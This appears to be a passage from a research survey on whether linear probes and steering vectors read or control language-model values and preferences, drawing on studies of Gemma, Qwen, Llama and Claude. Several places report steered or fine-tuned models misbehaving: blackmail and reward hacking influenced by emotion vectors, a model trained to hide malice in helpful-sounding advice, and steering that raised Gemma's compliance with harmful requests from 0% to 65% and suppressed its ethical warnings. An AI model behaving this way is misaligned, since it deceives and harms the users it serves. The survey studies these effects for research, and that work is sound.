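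The answer format alone probably doesn't explain the conflict, since Bhattarai and Alhanai cite earlier work in which multiple-choice results generally agreed with free-text results. A better test would compute $d'$ and the signal-to-noise ratio for the 50 behaviors and compare them with the change from the unsteered model, using steering strengths that leave the text coherent. There is good evidence that separability predicts how easily steering moves a choice between two written answers, but little reason to extend this finding to free text.

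### Directions that overlap with other features

Although more clearly encoded directions have more influence on behavior on average, researchers have found several directions that they can read but can't use to control the output. One reason is that a direction may carry information besides what its name suggests.

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, asked Llama-3.1-8B several thousand medical exam questions, ten times each. Liu calls it "overthinking" when the model reasoned at length and got a question wrong that it answered correctly in at least six of the ten attempts. A probe on the last token of the finished answer distinguished overthinking from other errors with an AUROC of 0.67, which is modest but clearly better than chance. Distinguishing overthinking from correct answers was easier, with an accuracy of 81.5%.

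If this information controlled the errors, steering away from overthinking should have corrected some of them. Liu tried 29 versions of linear steering, mostly on 1,273 test questions, and none reliably improved accuracy. The probe's confidence about an answer was also uncorrelated with the effect of steering on that answer ($r = -0.002$), though Liu doesn't explain how this correlation was calculated. When Liu used the same code to steer the model toward refusal, the model refused more requests, so a programming error is an unlikely explanation.

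The direction did affect the output. Steering changed between 38% and 56% of the answers in the conditions that Liu examined in detail, but it broke correct answers as well as fixing wrong ones. To find out why, Liu split the direction for each type of error into a part that it shares with the other types and a part of its own. If $\bar v$ is the average of the directions for all the types, the specificity of direction $v$ is the share of its squared length that is perpendicular to $\bar v$:

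$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\lVert v - \operatorname{proj}_{\bar v} v \rVert^2}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

The specificity of the overthinking direction was only 0.12, so 88% of the direction was common to errors in general. Steering along the common part on all the questions lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points. The refusal direction had a specificity of 0.999, but the comparison favors refusal because the average included only directions for errors. When Liu added refusal to the average, specificity was 0.85 for refusal and 0.34 for overthinking.

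A value direction could have the same problem. If the honest examples are also more careful and better informed than the dishonest ones, subtracting the honesty direction may make the model worse at understanding cars. Its failure to mention a gearbox would then be weak evidence about its honesty. A less rigid intervention may do less damage. Liu trained a small network to adjust each activation according to its content, which corrected 140 answers and made 104 correct answers wrong, raising accuracy by 2.8 points.

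At the end of the question, before the model had written anything, the probe's balanced accuracy was 54.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. So most of what the probe detected later arose while the model was writing its answer.

This result shouldn't count heavily against steering a model's values, because correcting a diagnosis is harder than shifting a preference. Liu points out that a model can decide to refuse at the first token, whereas a correct medical answer requires many correct steps in a row. A single fixed vector may be enough to cause a refusal but not to correct a medical answer.

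### Information that serves another purpose

Some readable information may only help a model follow the text. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) studied the realization effect from behavioral economics. People who have lost money on paper tend to take more risk to win it back, whereas people who have actually paid the loss tend to take less. They built a direction in Gemma 3 4B from 756 pairs of prompts that differed in whether a gain or loss was still open or already settled. The direction also separated new prompts, including some written by a different model.

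The model then chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and rated its appetite for risk from 1 to 5. The internal score did not significantly predict the wager after the researchers controlled for the type of scenario, the amounts involved and similar features of the prompts. With these controls, a score one standard deviation higher went with a wager 5 francs larger. Without them, the difference was 84 francs and very unlikely to be due to chance, which would have looked like good evidence that an internal score predicts behavior. Within matched pairs, the difference in score had almost no relation to the difference in wager ($r = 0.07$) or in risk rating ($r = 0.001$).

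Steering also gave no evidence that the direction controls risk-taking. A push toward "settled" raised the average wager by 7 francs, and an equal push toward "open" raised it by 12, with a median change of zero in both cases. If the direction controlled risk-taking, one of the two pushes should have lowered wagers.

Gemma probably uses its representation of whether a loss is settled to follow the story, not to set the wager. In a larger set of answers from several models, Walsh and Barkett found that the wording of the outcome mattered but the human pattern didn't appear, so there may have been no realization effect for the direction to control. The direction may also have been a poor way to manipulate the concept. When the researchers asked the model directly whether an outcome was settled, a strong push along the direction raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14% to 20%. This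 check is less reliable because an error repeated the instructions in some prompts, but it suggests that even the most closely related judgment hardly depended on the direction.

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, describe a similar gap in agents, which are models that act over many steps. They use "value" in the reinforcement learning sense of the future reward expected from an action, so their results concern good and bad moves, not moral values. In one task, an agent crosses a five-by-five grid, discovering obstacles along the way. In another, it searches a simulated online shop for a product that matches a description. The researchers trained linear probes to identify the best available action from the activations.

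| Model | Task | Probe right, agent wrong | Agent wrong in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Grid | 58.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Grid | 37.5% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Grid | 34.2% | 35.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Shop | 43.9% | 51.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Shop | 39.8% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Shop | 39.8% | 50.1% |

In the grid, the probe identified the best move in nearly every case where the agent chose a worse one. Luo and colleagues conclude that the models represent which action is better and fail to use this information. But the researchers trained the probe on the right answers, and the activations contain an accurate map of the squares seen so far. The probe may have learned to combine parts of that map into a ranking that the model never computes.

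The researchers mainly reply that the probe also works where the agent must go around an obstacle, while a simple rule based on straight-line grid distance fails there. But that rule ignores obstacles, so a probe needs only some information about them to beat it. In the shop, a rule that counts words shared with the product description was already a strong predictor. A control task like Hewitt and Liang's, in which the probe learns arbitrary move rankings from the same activations, would help show how much of the ranking comes from the probe itself.

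### Directions that later layers don't read

The same information can often be read along several directions, and the one that separates the examples best may steer behavior poorly. Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) showed this for a model's decision to run code in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*. Their models began each step with a heading such as "Reasoning" or "Code", and the researchers recorded the activation at the marker just before the heading's name. They then compared several directions that distinguish the two headings in Llama-3.1-70B. They scaled the directions to the same length and used each to steer the model away from code on 200 math problems.

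| Direction | AUROC | Code calls per problem under steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.945 | 0.235 |
| Difference of means, adjusted for spread | 0.961 | 0.405 |
| Linear probe | 1.000 | 1.235 |
| Random direction | 0.614 | 1.680 |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 0.631 | 1.755 |

The probe separated the headings perfectly, but steering along its direction reduced code calls by only about a quarter compared with steering in a random direction. Steering along the difference of means reduced them by 86%. All the vectors had the same length, so length can't explain the gap.

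Adding a vector to an activation matters only as far as later layers respond to it. If a later layer multiplies the activation by a matrix $W$, then

$$W(h + \alpha v) = Wh + \alpha Wv$$

When $Wv$ is close to zero, that layer computes almost the same thing as before, however well $v$ separates the examples.

The two-number example used earlier for separability shows that a direction can separate two groups better yet have less effect on behavior. The difference of means was (3, 4), while linear discriminant analysis gave a direction proportional to (3, 0.25), which separated the groups about twice as well. Suppose later layers use only the second number to determine whether the model mentions the gearbox. A push of length 1 along the difference of means raises that number by 0.8, while a push of the same length along the better-separating direction raises it by 0.08, about a tenth as much.

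Luo and colleagues found much the same in their agents. Steering along the probe's direction had small and inconsistent effects on which action the agent chose. They did better by estimating how activations change when one action is worth more than another. Let $\Delta h_i$ be the difference between two activations, $\Delta q_i$ the corresponding difference in expected reward, $w_i$ the weight of comparison $i$, and $\lambda$ a constant that keeps the estimate from becoming too large. In the shop, where $\Delta q_i$ is a single number, their method amounts to

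$$B = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, \Delta q_i\, \Delta h_i}{\sum_i w_i\, (\Delta q_i)^2 + \lambda}$$

This vector is a weighted average of differences between activations, so it is closely related to the difference of means. It shifted the agents' choices more consistently, especially at later layers. When the researchers used the probe to decide which action to favor and the vector to steer toward it, Qwen2.5-32B's average reward in the shop rose from 0.358 to 0.452.

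Zou and colleagues had already seen this pattern in 2023, when logistic regression gave the most accurate utility direction but one of the least effective for steering. These results don't contradict the correlation that Bhattarai and Alhanai found, because they compared different behaviors and always used the difference of means. But they mean that an honesty direction from a trained probe could have a higher AUROC and less influence than a kindness direction from a difference of means only because the researcher found the two directions with different methods.

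### Steering without readability

Conversely, steering can work even when researchers can't read the relevant information. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studied simple word tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or a country's capital. For each task, Nadaf took the average activation on prompts with worked examples and subtracted the average on prompts without any. Adding the resulting vector to the activations on a new prompt often made the model perform the task without examples.

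Nadaf used the logit lens to read the answer from the activations. This method converts activations from earlier layers into token scores by applying the model's own final step to them. Nadaf counted the answer as readable if the correct token was among the ten highest-scoring tokens in more than 10% of cases at some layer, and counted steering as successful if more than 10% of the resulting answers were correct.

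Nadaf expected to find many cases in which the answer was readable with the logit lens but steering failed. Only 3 of the 72 combinations of 12 tasks and 6 models fit that description. In 10 others, steering succeeded although the answer wasn't readable with the logit lens at any layer. A more flexible probe recovered the answer in 5 of those 10, so the limits of the logit lens explain some of these cases. In the other 5, none of the methods recovered it.

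These cases concern whether the answer is readable in the unsteered model, not how well the examples used to build the steering vector separate, so they don't refute a link between separability and steerability. Steering worked best in early layers (2 to 8), while answers became readable only in late ones (28 to 32). So the vector may determine which task the model performs, and later layers may work out the answer. An honesty direction could similarly affect how the model interprets a customer's question many layers before the activations show whether it will mention the gearbox.

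The findings also undermine the common practice of judging whether a direction matters by the tokens it favors. In Nadaf's experiments, vectors that steered with over 90% accuracy favored incoherent tokens. Liu found that the overthinking direction favored equally incoherent fragments, such as "Knight" and "hra", and took this as a sign that the direction wasn't aligned with the model's output.

### Removal tests

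Even successful steering doesn't prove that a model normally uses a direction. A large push can produce activations that never occur in ordinary text, and the model may react to those in unusual ways. A removal test addresses this by deleting the direction and checking whether behavior changes:

$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v$$

If the dealer's model mentions defects just as often after a researcher removes the honesty direction, the behavior probably didn't depend on that direction. If the model mentions them less often, the researcher should compare the drop with the effect of removing random directions.

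In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues developed this into a general test of whether a model uses the information a probe can read. They removed one direction after another until a linear probe could no longer recover the property, then measured how the model's predictions changed. Removing one direction may not be enough, because models often encode the same information along several. A model that still mentions the gearbox after one honesty direction is removed might be relying on another.

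Deleting a direction can also shift the model toward one end of it. In the earlier example, honest text scored 6.4 on average and dishonest text scored 1.4. Deleting the direction gives every conversation a score of 0, which is lower than typical dishonest text, so a drop in disclosure could mean that the researcher had pushed the model toward dishonesty. Setting every score to the midpoint of 3.9 would avoid this.

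The results can be hard to interpret. In Liu's removal test, removing the overthinking direction lowered accuracy on the medical questions by 3.6 points. On a subset of 300 questions, removing it lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, while removing each of ten random directions raised accuracy by 0.3 points on average and never lowered it by more than 2.0. So the model used something along this direction, even though adding the direction had not improved its answers. Liu says the direction may either overlap with what the model needs for medical reasoning or be a necessary part of that reasoning.

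But removing the direction may not have removed the information about overthinking. In a separate check, Liu found three error directions using half of the data and removed them from the other half. The error classifier's accuracy fell by only 0.2 points, so most of the readable information remained. The drop in medical accuracy is therefore evidence that the model uses the direction, but not that it uses the information the probe detected.

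Chen and colleagues got clearer effects on tool use. Adding their direction lowered Llama-3.1-70B's tool calls from 3.53 to 0.82 per math problem, and removing it raised them to 4.31. The other four models showed the same pattern on these problems. We would expect these opposite effects if the direction normally holds tool use back. However, Llama-3.1-70B's activations at tool steps were almost perpendicular to the direction, so removing it should have changed them very little. Chen and colleagues don't explain this, and note that a change at one step affects all later steps. They compared removal only with the unmodified model. Removing random directions at the same points would show whether any small disturbance leads to extra tool calls.

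## Do internal scores predict the choices a model makes?

To test whether an internal score predicts a model's behavior, researchers must record the score without changing the model's activations, then compare it with what the model does. Steering and removal experiments instead test the effects of changing activations. The most developed work on prediction studies choices between two options. Researchers use thousands of these choices to calculate one number for each option, then try to predict that number from the model's activations.

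### From choices to utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time, asked which state of the world each model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair in both orders, so a model that always answers "A" appears indifferent between the two.

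They then estimated a fitted utility for each option, which is a number chosen so that differences between options explain the model's choices. In the version they used, the utility of option $x$ varies randomly around a mean $m_x$ with variance $s_x^2$, and the model picks whichever option has the higher utility at that moment:

$$P(\text{picks } x \text{ over } y) = \Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{s_x^2 + s_y^2}}$$

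Suppose the used-car dealer's model can describe a car, answer a complaint, or rewrite a service record to hide a fault. It picks the description over the complaint 84% of the time, and the complaint over the rewriting 69% of the time. If we fix the denominator at 1, the differences in utility are 1.0 and 0.5, because $\Phi(1) = 0.84$ and $\Phi(0.5) = 0.69$, so the three utilities could be 1.5, 0.5 and 0. With these utilities, we would expect the model to pick the description over the rewriting $\Phi(1.5)$, or 93%, of the time. If it did so only 60% of the time, no three numbers would fit all its choices. Predicting choices that weren't used in the fitting therefore tests whether the preferences are coherent.

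Larger models did better on this test. The largest also had cycles (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) in fewer than 1% of the triples sampled. Mazeika and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict each outcome's utility from the model's activations on its description. In larger models, the probes explained the choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did, though this is the accuracy at the best layer, which slightly overstates how well the probes do.

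These choices show only stated values, because the model says which event it would prefer and nothing happens as a result. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time. So utilities fitted to "A or B" choices predict free-text answers to some extent, but those answers are also only stated values.

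### Predicting which task a model will do

Gilg and colleagues used tasks instead of imagined events. They showed Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks at a time and had them choose one to complete. This choice is enacted behavior, though of a modest kind. The 6,000 tasks included real users' requests, competition math, harmful requests and requests that put two values in conflict.

For each task $i$, the researchers fitted a utility $\mu_i$ and recorded the activation $h_i$ from a prompt that contained only that task. They trained the probe by ridge regression, which looks for weights that predict the utilities well while keeping the weights small:

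$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \sum_i \left(\mu_i - w^\top h_i - b\right)^2 + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The penalty $\alpha$ makes the probe less likely to fit noise. The study used 4,000 tasks for training, 1,000 for choosing $\alpha$ and 1,000 for testing. The test utilities came from a separate round of choices. The study calls the weights $w$ the preference vector.

Because the probe reads each task in isolation, it can't simply read off a choice that the model is about to announce. It has to give each task a score that works against any opponent. The correlations between its predictions and the fitted utilities were high, and fell only moderately when the researchers tested it on topics that they had left out of training:

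| Model | New tasks | New topics |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.867 | 0.834 |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.943 | 0.872 |

In an earlier forum report on the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a probe on Gemma with a correlation of 0.86 picked the winner of a pair 77% of the time. Repeating the experiment with different random seeds produced utilities that correlated with the original ones at 0.94, so measuring Gemma's choices again would predict them better than the probe does. However, the probe can score a new task from a single pass through the model, without any choices.

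### How much of the score comes from the text

If a model tends to choose fiction and avoid harmful requests, a probe can predict its choices just by recognizing fiction and harmful requests. Gilg and colleagues therefore used the text-only baseline described earlier, a probe on the output of a text encoder (Qwen3-Embedding-8B). The probes on the two models' own activations beat this baseline by more on new topics than on familiar ones.

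The forum report used a much smaller encoder, which reached only 0.35 on new topics, against 0.82 for the probe. It also tested a probe on activations from the base version of Gemma, which had learned only to predict text, and this probe reached 0.63. The base model's activations therefore predict a good part of what the assistant will choose. They probably do so by reflecting the content of the tasks, which a large model represents in more detail than a small encoder does. The further gain from the assistant's activations is better evidence that the probe detects something about preferences.

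After training the probe on Gemma, Gilg and colleagues deleted its direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process. The later probes predicted preferences for new tasks from familiar topics nearly as well as the first, but failed on new topics. Many directions can therefore predict preferences from topic-specific cues, but the part that generalizes across topics is concentrated in the first one.

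True statements also scored higher than false ones on the preference vector, with the two groups 1.9 standard deviations apart in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. This is surprising because the probe was trained on task choices. But the text encoder did about as well in some of these tests, which weakens the result as evidence about the model's own preferences.

### Changing the preference but not the task

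If the score reflects only the content of a task, it should stay the same when the model's preference changes. Gilg and colleagues tested this by adding instructions such as "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese" and comparing the change in how often the model chose each task with the change in the task's score. The two changes correlated at about 0.95 on tasks about the subject named in the instructions. In the forum report, the correlation was also 0.95 for those tasks but 0.65 over all tasks.

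A harder version set two preferences against each other. For example, the researchers might tell a model that it loves cheese and finds math tedious, then offer it a math problem about cheese. The changes still correlated at 0.86 to 0.88. In the subtlest version, the instructions were a ten-sentence biography. Only one sentence differed, expressing either a fascination with some subject or a dislike of it. The researchers ranked 50 tasks by how much this sentence changed their scores. The task about that subject came first in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen.

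These tests rule out a score that depends on the task alone, but not one that depends on the whole text, because anyone who reads "You adore cheese" can guess which tasks the model will now choose. A demanding text-only baseline would have another language model predict the choice from the same instructions. In the dealer example, a probe that detected the instruction "always be honest about faults" would add little to what we can learn by reading the instruction.

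Gilg and colleagues did include a text baseline in one experiment of this type. They gave Gemma harmful requests and harmless ones on the same topics, each followed by a prewritten reply that complied. They measured the score at the end of the reply, once with no special instructions and once with instructions to be Damien Kross, a character who enjoys cruelty.

| Score for harmful minus harmless | Preference vector | Text encoder |
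|---|---|---|
| Default assistant | −4.52 | −3.23 |
| Cruel character | +1.15 | −1.01 |

When the model played a character who prefers harmful replies, the preference vector scored them higher than harmless ones, while the encoder's scores for the same text did not reverse. This is the clearest sign that the vector represents how good something is from the character's point of view. However, the reversal occurred only in Gemma and only at the end of a reply. In Qwen, and at the end of the user's message in both models, the gap in scores narrowed toward zero without changing sign. The encoder did reverse its scores for true and false statements under instructions to lie, so a text baseline can sometimes reproduce this kind of effect.

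### One probe, several characters

Gilg and colleagues tested the same idea on a full set of preferences. They had Gemma play six characters, including a mathematician, a slacker and Damien Kross, and fitted new utilities for each. They then applied the probe trained on the default assistant to Gemma's activations in character.

The probe predicted every other character's choices better than the assistant's own utilities did, which suggests that it represents more than what the assistant likes. The cruel character's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's utilities, but +0.24 with the probe's predictions. With the number of training tasks held at 2,000, the average correlation for a new character rose from 0.49 when the probe was trained on one character to 0.71 when it was trained on four.

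But a correlation of 0.24 is far below 0.867, and the probes never fully adapted. Using only characters other than the default assistant, the researchers trained a probe on one character and applied it while Gemma played another. On average, its predictions correlated at 0.67 with the first character's preferences but only 0.43 with those of the character Gemma was playing.

The result for Damien Kross is also fragile. In the forum report, which used the same character with different tasks and a different token, the correlation was −0.16. The sign changed between two versions of one project, which is a good reason not to rely on the probe when a model's preferences are very different from those in the training data.

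Training can change preferences more deeply than instructions can. When the researchers trained Qwen-3.5-122B to be sadistic, it picked the harmful task 78% of the time, and the original probe no longer predicted its choices ($r = -0.10$). In a smaller Llama model, a probe still predicted choices after training gave the model milder characters, and the correlation was 0.25 for a version that another group had trained to hide malice in helpful-sounding advice. A developer who wants to know whether further training has changed a model's preferences should therefore collect its choices again and retrain the probe.

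### Why steering worked better the second time

The forum report found that the probe's direction only weakly influenced choices, while the later paper found that it controlled them almost completely. Both studies steered Gemma in the same basic way, by adding the direction to the activations on one task's tokens and subtracting it from those on the other's.

| | Forum report | Gilg and colleagues |
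|---|---|---|
| Layer of the direction | 31 | 23 |
| Token used to train the probe | Start of the model's turn | End of the user's message |
| Test pairs | 300 on which the model was undecided | 150 balanced for harmful content |
| Push, relative to average activation length | 3% | 6% |
| Effect on choice | Shift of about 17% | From about 0.01 to about 0.99 |

The choice of pairs can't explain the improvement, since undecided pairs should be the easiest to move. The stronger push may have helped, but the layer probably mattered more. When Gilg and colleagues tried 20 layers, the effect was concentrated in layers 17 to 26 and disappeared above layer 35.

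A further experiment suggests why. The researchers replaced the activation at the end of the user's message with the one from a run that had the two tasks in the opposite order. This reversed the model's choice more than half the time at layers 28 to 34, but had almost no effect at layer 24 and below. So the model seems to compare the tasks in the middle layers and then store the result at the end of the message. By layer 31, changing the activations on the tasks themselves would mostly be too late to affect the choice.

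The figure of 0.99 is somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the layer using pairs from the same pool of tasks and settled on the range of strengths after seeing the results. Pushing only one of the two tasks had about half the effect. But random directions had no effect, and the effect in Gemma is very large even if 0.99 is somewhat too high.

The probe predicted utilities better in Qwen than in Gemma, but steering hardly changed Qwen's choices. The largest change in choice probability at the standard strength was 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma, and steering at up to 40 times that strength raised it only to 0.17. These results don't demonstrate that the preference vector influences Qwen's choices, but the pilot used only ten pairs, and Qwen's architecture, which sends each token through only some of its parts, may need other steering methods.

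Even in Gemma, deleting the direction left 98% to 99% of choices unchanged. Gemma can evidently choose without it, perhaps because other directions carry the same information. Deleting a random direction changed more of them, between 4% and 25%. A random direction should carry almost no information the model uses, so this control is hard to interpret.

### Emotion concepts

Researchers can avoid training a probe on choices by finding the direction from other data. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic did this for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "blissful" and "hostile". The researchers averaged the activations for each emotion, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed the main patterns of variation found in neutral text.

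The researchers then measured the model's preferences among 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. The model compared every pair in both orders, and the researchers turned the results into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. In separate conversations, they asked how the model would feel about each activity and recorded the emotion scores on the words describing the activity.

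The "blissful" score correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71 and the "hostile" score at −0.74. These were among the strongest correlations from 171 candidates, but luck can't explain them, because with 64 activities the strongest correlation from 171 unrelated scores would typically stay below 0.4. So a direction that the researchers found in stories predicts choices without being trained on them, which is an advantage over a probe trained on choices.

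A more serious problem is that a text classifier that recognized hostility would probably predict the same preferences, since activities such as defrauding the elderly are hostile. Gilg and colleagues' encoder baseline would be very useful for testing this. The model was also only asked which activity it would rather do and did neither, and Sofroniew and colleagues themselves call the preferences self-reported.

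The steering experiment provides evidence that these vectors influence the model's choices. Adding the "blissful" vector on the words for half of the activities raised those activities' Elo scores by 212 on average, while adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had an even chance of being chosen over another would be chosen about 77% of the time after the first change and about 15% of the time after the second. Across 35 emotions, the correlation between an emotion's score and preference predicted how much steering with its vector changed preference ($r = 0.85$).

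The study also measured emotion scores at the last token before a reply. Across eight user messages, such as one about ignoring chest pains, these scores correlated at 0.87 with the average scores during the reply, while scores at the end of the user's message correlated at only 0.59. Both correlations compare internal scores from the same vectors, so they don't show that the earlier scores predict behavior. To test that, someone would have to judge the emotion in the reply from its text.

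Chen, Arditi and colleagues use a similar kind of direction. According to Gilg and colleagues, this work extracts "persona vectors" for traits such as evil and sycophancy and uses them to predict and steer behavior. Any such prediction has to work among conversations with the same instructions, because if half of the conversations tell the model to be evil, a score taken before the reply can succeed just by detecting that instruction.

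Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion vectors represent the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming phrase rather than a lasting state of the assistant, so an emotion score from one point in a conversation may be a poor predictor of what the model will do ten messages later. Steering with these vectors also influenced serious misbehavior, including blackmail and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), but this doesn't show that the scores predict misbehavior when the model isn't being steered.

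Calling these patterns "functional emotions" is controversial. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that the representations change the model's output but don't reorganize attention, decision speed and motivation the way emotions do in animals. If this is right, we should be careful about assuming that a model with a high "desperate" score will behave as a desperate person would.

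### Different activations behind the same text

Text-only baselines are a problem for all of these studies because the score and the choice both depend on the text. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) avoided this problem by changing the model's activations while keeping the text fixed. They found an activation direction for valence, or how good or bad a state is, by contrasting passages about contentment or relief with passages about distress or dread.

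A model first wrote short passages about visits to two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. The researchers then ran the finished text through the model again, adding the valence direction only during the passages about one zone. They then turned steering off and asked the model which zone it wanted to continue in. The text was identical in all conditions, so the earlier steering could affect the answer only through the model's cache, which stores intermediate results from earlier tokens for use in processing later ones.

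In five of seven models, a more positive push made the model more likely to choose the steered zone, and a negative push made it less likely. Random directions and directions for unrelated contrasts, such as indoor versus outdoor, had much smaller effects. Since the text never changed, no text-only baseline could predict these differences. The two exceptions were Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B. Gilg and colleagues could control almost every choice in Gemma using a different evaluative direction, so the result for one such direction doesn't necessarily apply to another, even in the same model.

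The steering seems to make the zone itself look better or worse, rather than acting through the model's own mood. When the passages described visits by someone called Maya, steering them changed the model's choice by about as much. It also changed the model's guess about where a third person, who had never visited either zone, would want to go.

Berg and Kaiser also compared versions of OLMo-2-32B from different stages of training. The valence direction was nearly the same in every version, but it had little effect on choice in the base model. Most of the effect appeared during direct preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of answers to favor the better one. So a model can have a value-related direction well before that direction affects its choices, and the direction's presence alone doesn't show that it will predict them.

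In another experiment, OLMo could call a tool that removed the steering, but it wasn't told what the steering did. It called the tool in about 35% of rounds under strong negative steering, 4% to 5% under positive steering and 7% under random directions. Because calling a tool is a different action from choosing a zone, this result makes it more likely that the direction matters for behavior in general. But in all these experiments the researchers set the valence themselves. They didn't test whether variation in an unsteered model's valence score predicts its choices.

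### Preferences that don't work as incentives

The main objection to preference vectors is that a probe trained on choices may predict only more choices of the same kind. It might correctly predict that the dealer's model would rather describe a car than answer a complaint, but fail to predict how well the model answers the complaint or whether the model mentions the gearbox.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether fitted utilities matter outside the choices used to fit them. They did not use activations. They fitted utilities for seven models over policies and over saving the lives of people from various countries, people of various religions, and animals. The utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889.

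The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described the task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. Each model wrote one version for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three language models judged which version was better without seeing the promised outcome. If the utilities worked as incentives, the models should have written better texts for outcomes they ranked highly.

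To check that the writing could improve at all, the researchers ran the same contest with other changes to the prompt:

| First version | Second version | First version wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-utility outcome | Low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Urged to do its best | Not urged | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" | Told it is "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
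| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The preferred outcome made no detectable difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, but urging the model to do well helped in 25 of them. A wider gap in utility between the two outcomes didn't help either, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays. The high-utility prompts did no better than ordinary prompts, although the gains from urging show that the models could have done better.

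This is strong evidence that a coherent ranking need not motivate effort. It is weaker evidence that the rankings have no effect on behavior. A model may treat the sponsor's promise as irrelevant to how an essay should read, much as a professional translator might do the same work whichever charity gets the fee. Also, earlier work by Slama and colleagues, cited by Zhou and Ackerman, found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Preferences may therefore affect behavior when the preferred thing is part of the decision, but not when it is only a reward.

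Second, the harmful outcomes did make the writing worse. The researchers picked these outcomes by hand because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, so the result doesn't test the fitted utilities. But it suggests that strong aversions can affect the quality of a model's work even if finer preferences don't. In three of the four groups of outcomes, the low-ranked options were still about saving lives, so most comparisons were between two good causes.

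Zhou and Ackerman's utilities, like those of Mazeika and colleagues, summarize what models say they would prefer, whereas Gilg and colleagues' utilities come from tasks that the models went on to do. Zhou and Ackerman's result therefore doesn't directly contradict that of Gilg and colleagues, but it raises the question of whether the preference vector would do any better outside pairwise choices.

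The text baselines and the tests on new topics counter the narrowest form of the objection, that the probe has only learned which subjects a model likes. The tests with instructions and characters also counter broader forms, because the preferences in them differ from those in the training data. But all of these tests measure choices between two tasks, so they don't show that the score predicts any other kind of behavior.

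Steering experiments give some indirect evidence that internal scores predict choices. When Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma toward higher preference throughout a conversation, its compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to 65%. They also gave it long business documents that contained a hidden ethical problem, such as a draft email tipping off a friend about an unannounced acquisition. Steering on the words that contained the problem could stop Gemma from pointing it out. In matching documents with no such problem, negative steering made Gemma raise a false alarm in 49% of cases, compared with 2% when they steered on a neutral passage.

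So in Gemma the preference vector influences refusals and ethical warnings as well as choices between tasks. The dealer's question is similar, since the failing gearbox is also an awkward fact in a longer text. To answer it, a researcher would record the unsteered score on the words about the gearbox before each reply in several hundred conversations, then check whether the score predicts better than a text-only baseline which replies mention the fault.

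## Do the same internal directions control what a model says and what it does?

Steering can change what a model says about itself, what it does, or both, but most researchers measure only one of these. Kocielnik and colleagues measured both in their study of risk-taking and found that a direction's effect depends largely on what researchers build it from.

### Three explanations of the gap

Suppose the used-car dealer's model rates the importance of honesty as 6 out of 7 and then leaves out the failing gearbox. One explanation is that the model has separate representations of honesty, and uses one when it describes itself and another when it writes to customers. Another is that a single representation affects the two outputs differently, perhaps because a reply also has to sell the car. The gap could also be an artifact of the prompts, since the questionnaire and the customer's message may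 put the model in such different internal states that its two outputs aren't comparable.

All three explanations predict the same mismatch, so comparing answers with actions doesn't show which is correct. Steering helps because a researcher can add the same vector at the same strength while the model fills in a questionnaire and, in a separate conversation, while it performs a task.

A simple linear model shows why this is informative. Let $q$ be the weights that turn an activation into a questionnaire answer, and $t$ the weights that turn it into an action. Steering by $\alpha v$ then changes the two outputs by

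$$\Delta_{\text{say}} = \alpha\, q \cdot v, \qquad \Delta_{\text{do}} = \alpha\, t \cdot v$$

If both outputs depend on one representation $r$, then $q = a\,r$ and $t = b\,r$. The ratio $\Delta_{\text{do}}/\Delta_{\text{say}}$ then equals $b/a$ for every direction, so a direction that strongly changes the answers must also change the actions in a fixed proportion. The same holds if the prompts only give the model different starting points. But if the representations are separate, one direction can change mostly answers and another mostly actions.

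Real models aren't linear, and a prompt can change which directions later layers respond to as well as set the starting point. Steering adds the same vector in both settings, but the contexts still differ, so it can weaken the prompt explanation without ruling it out.

### Nine ways to build a risk direction

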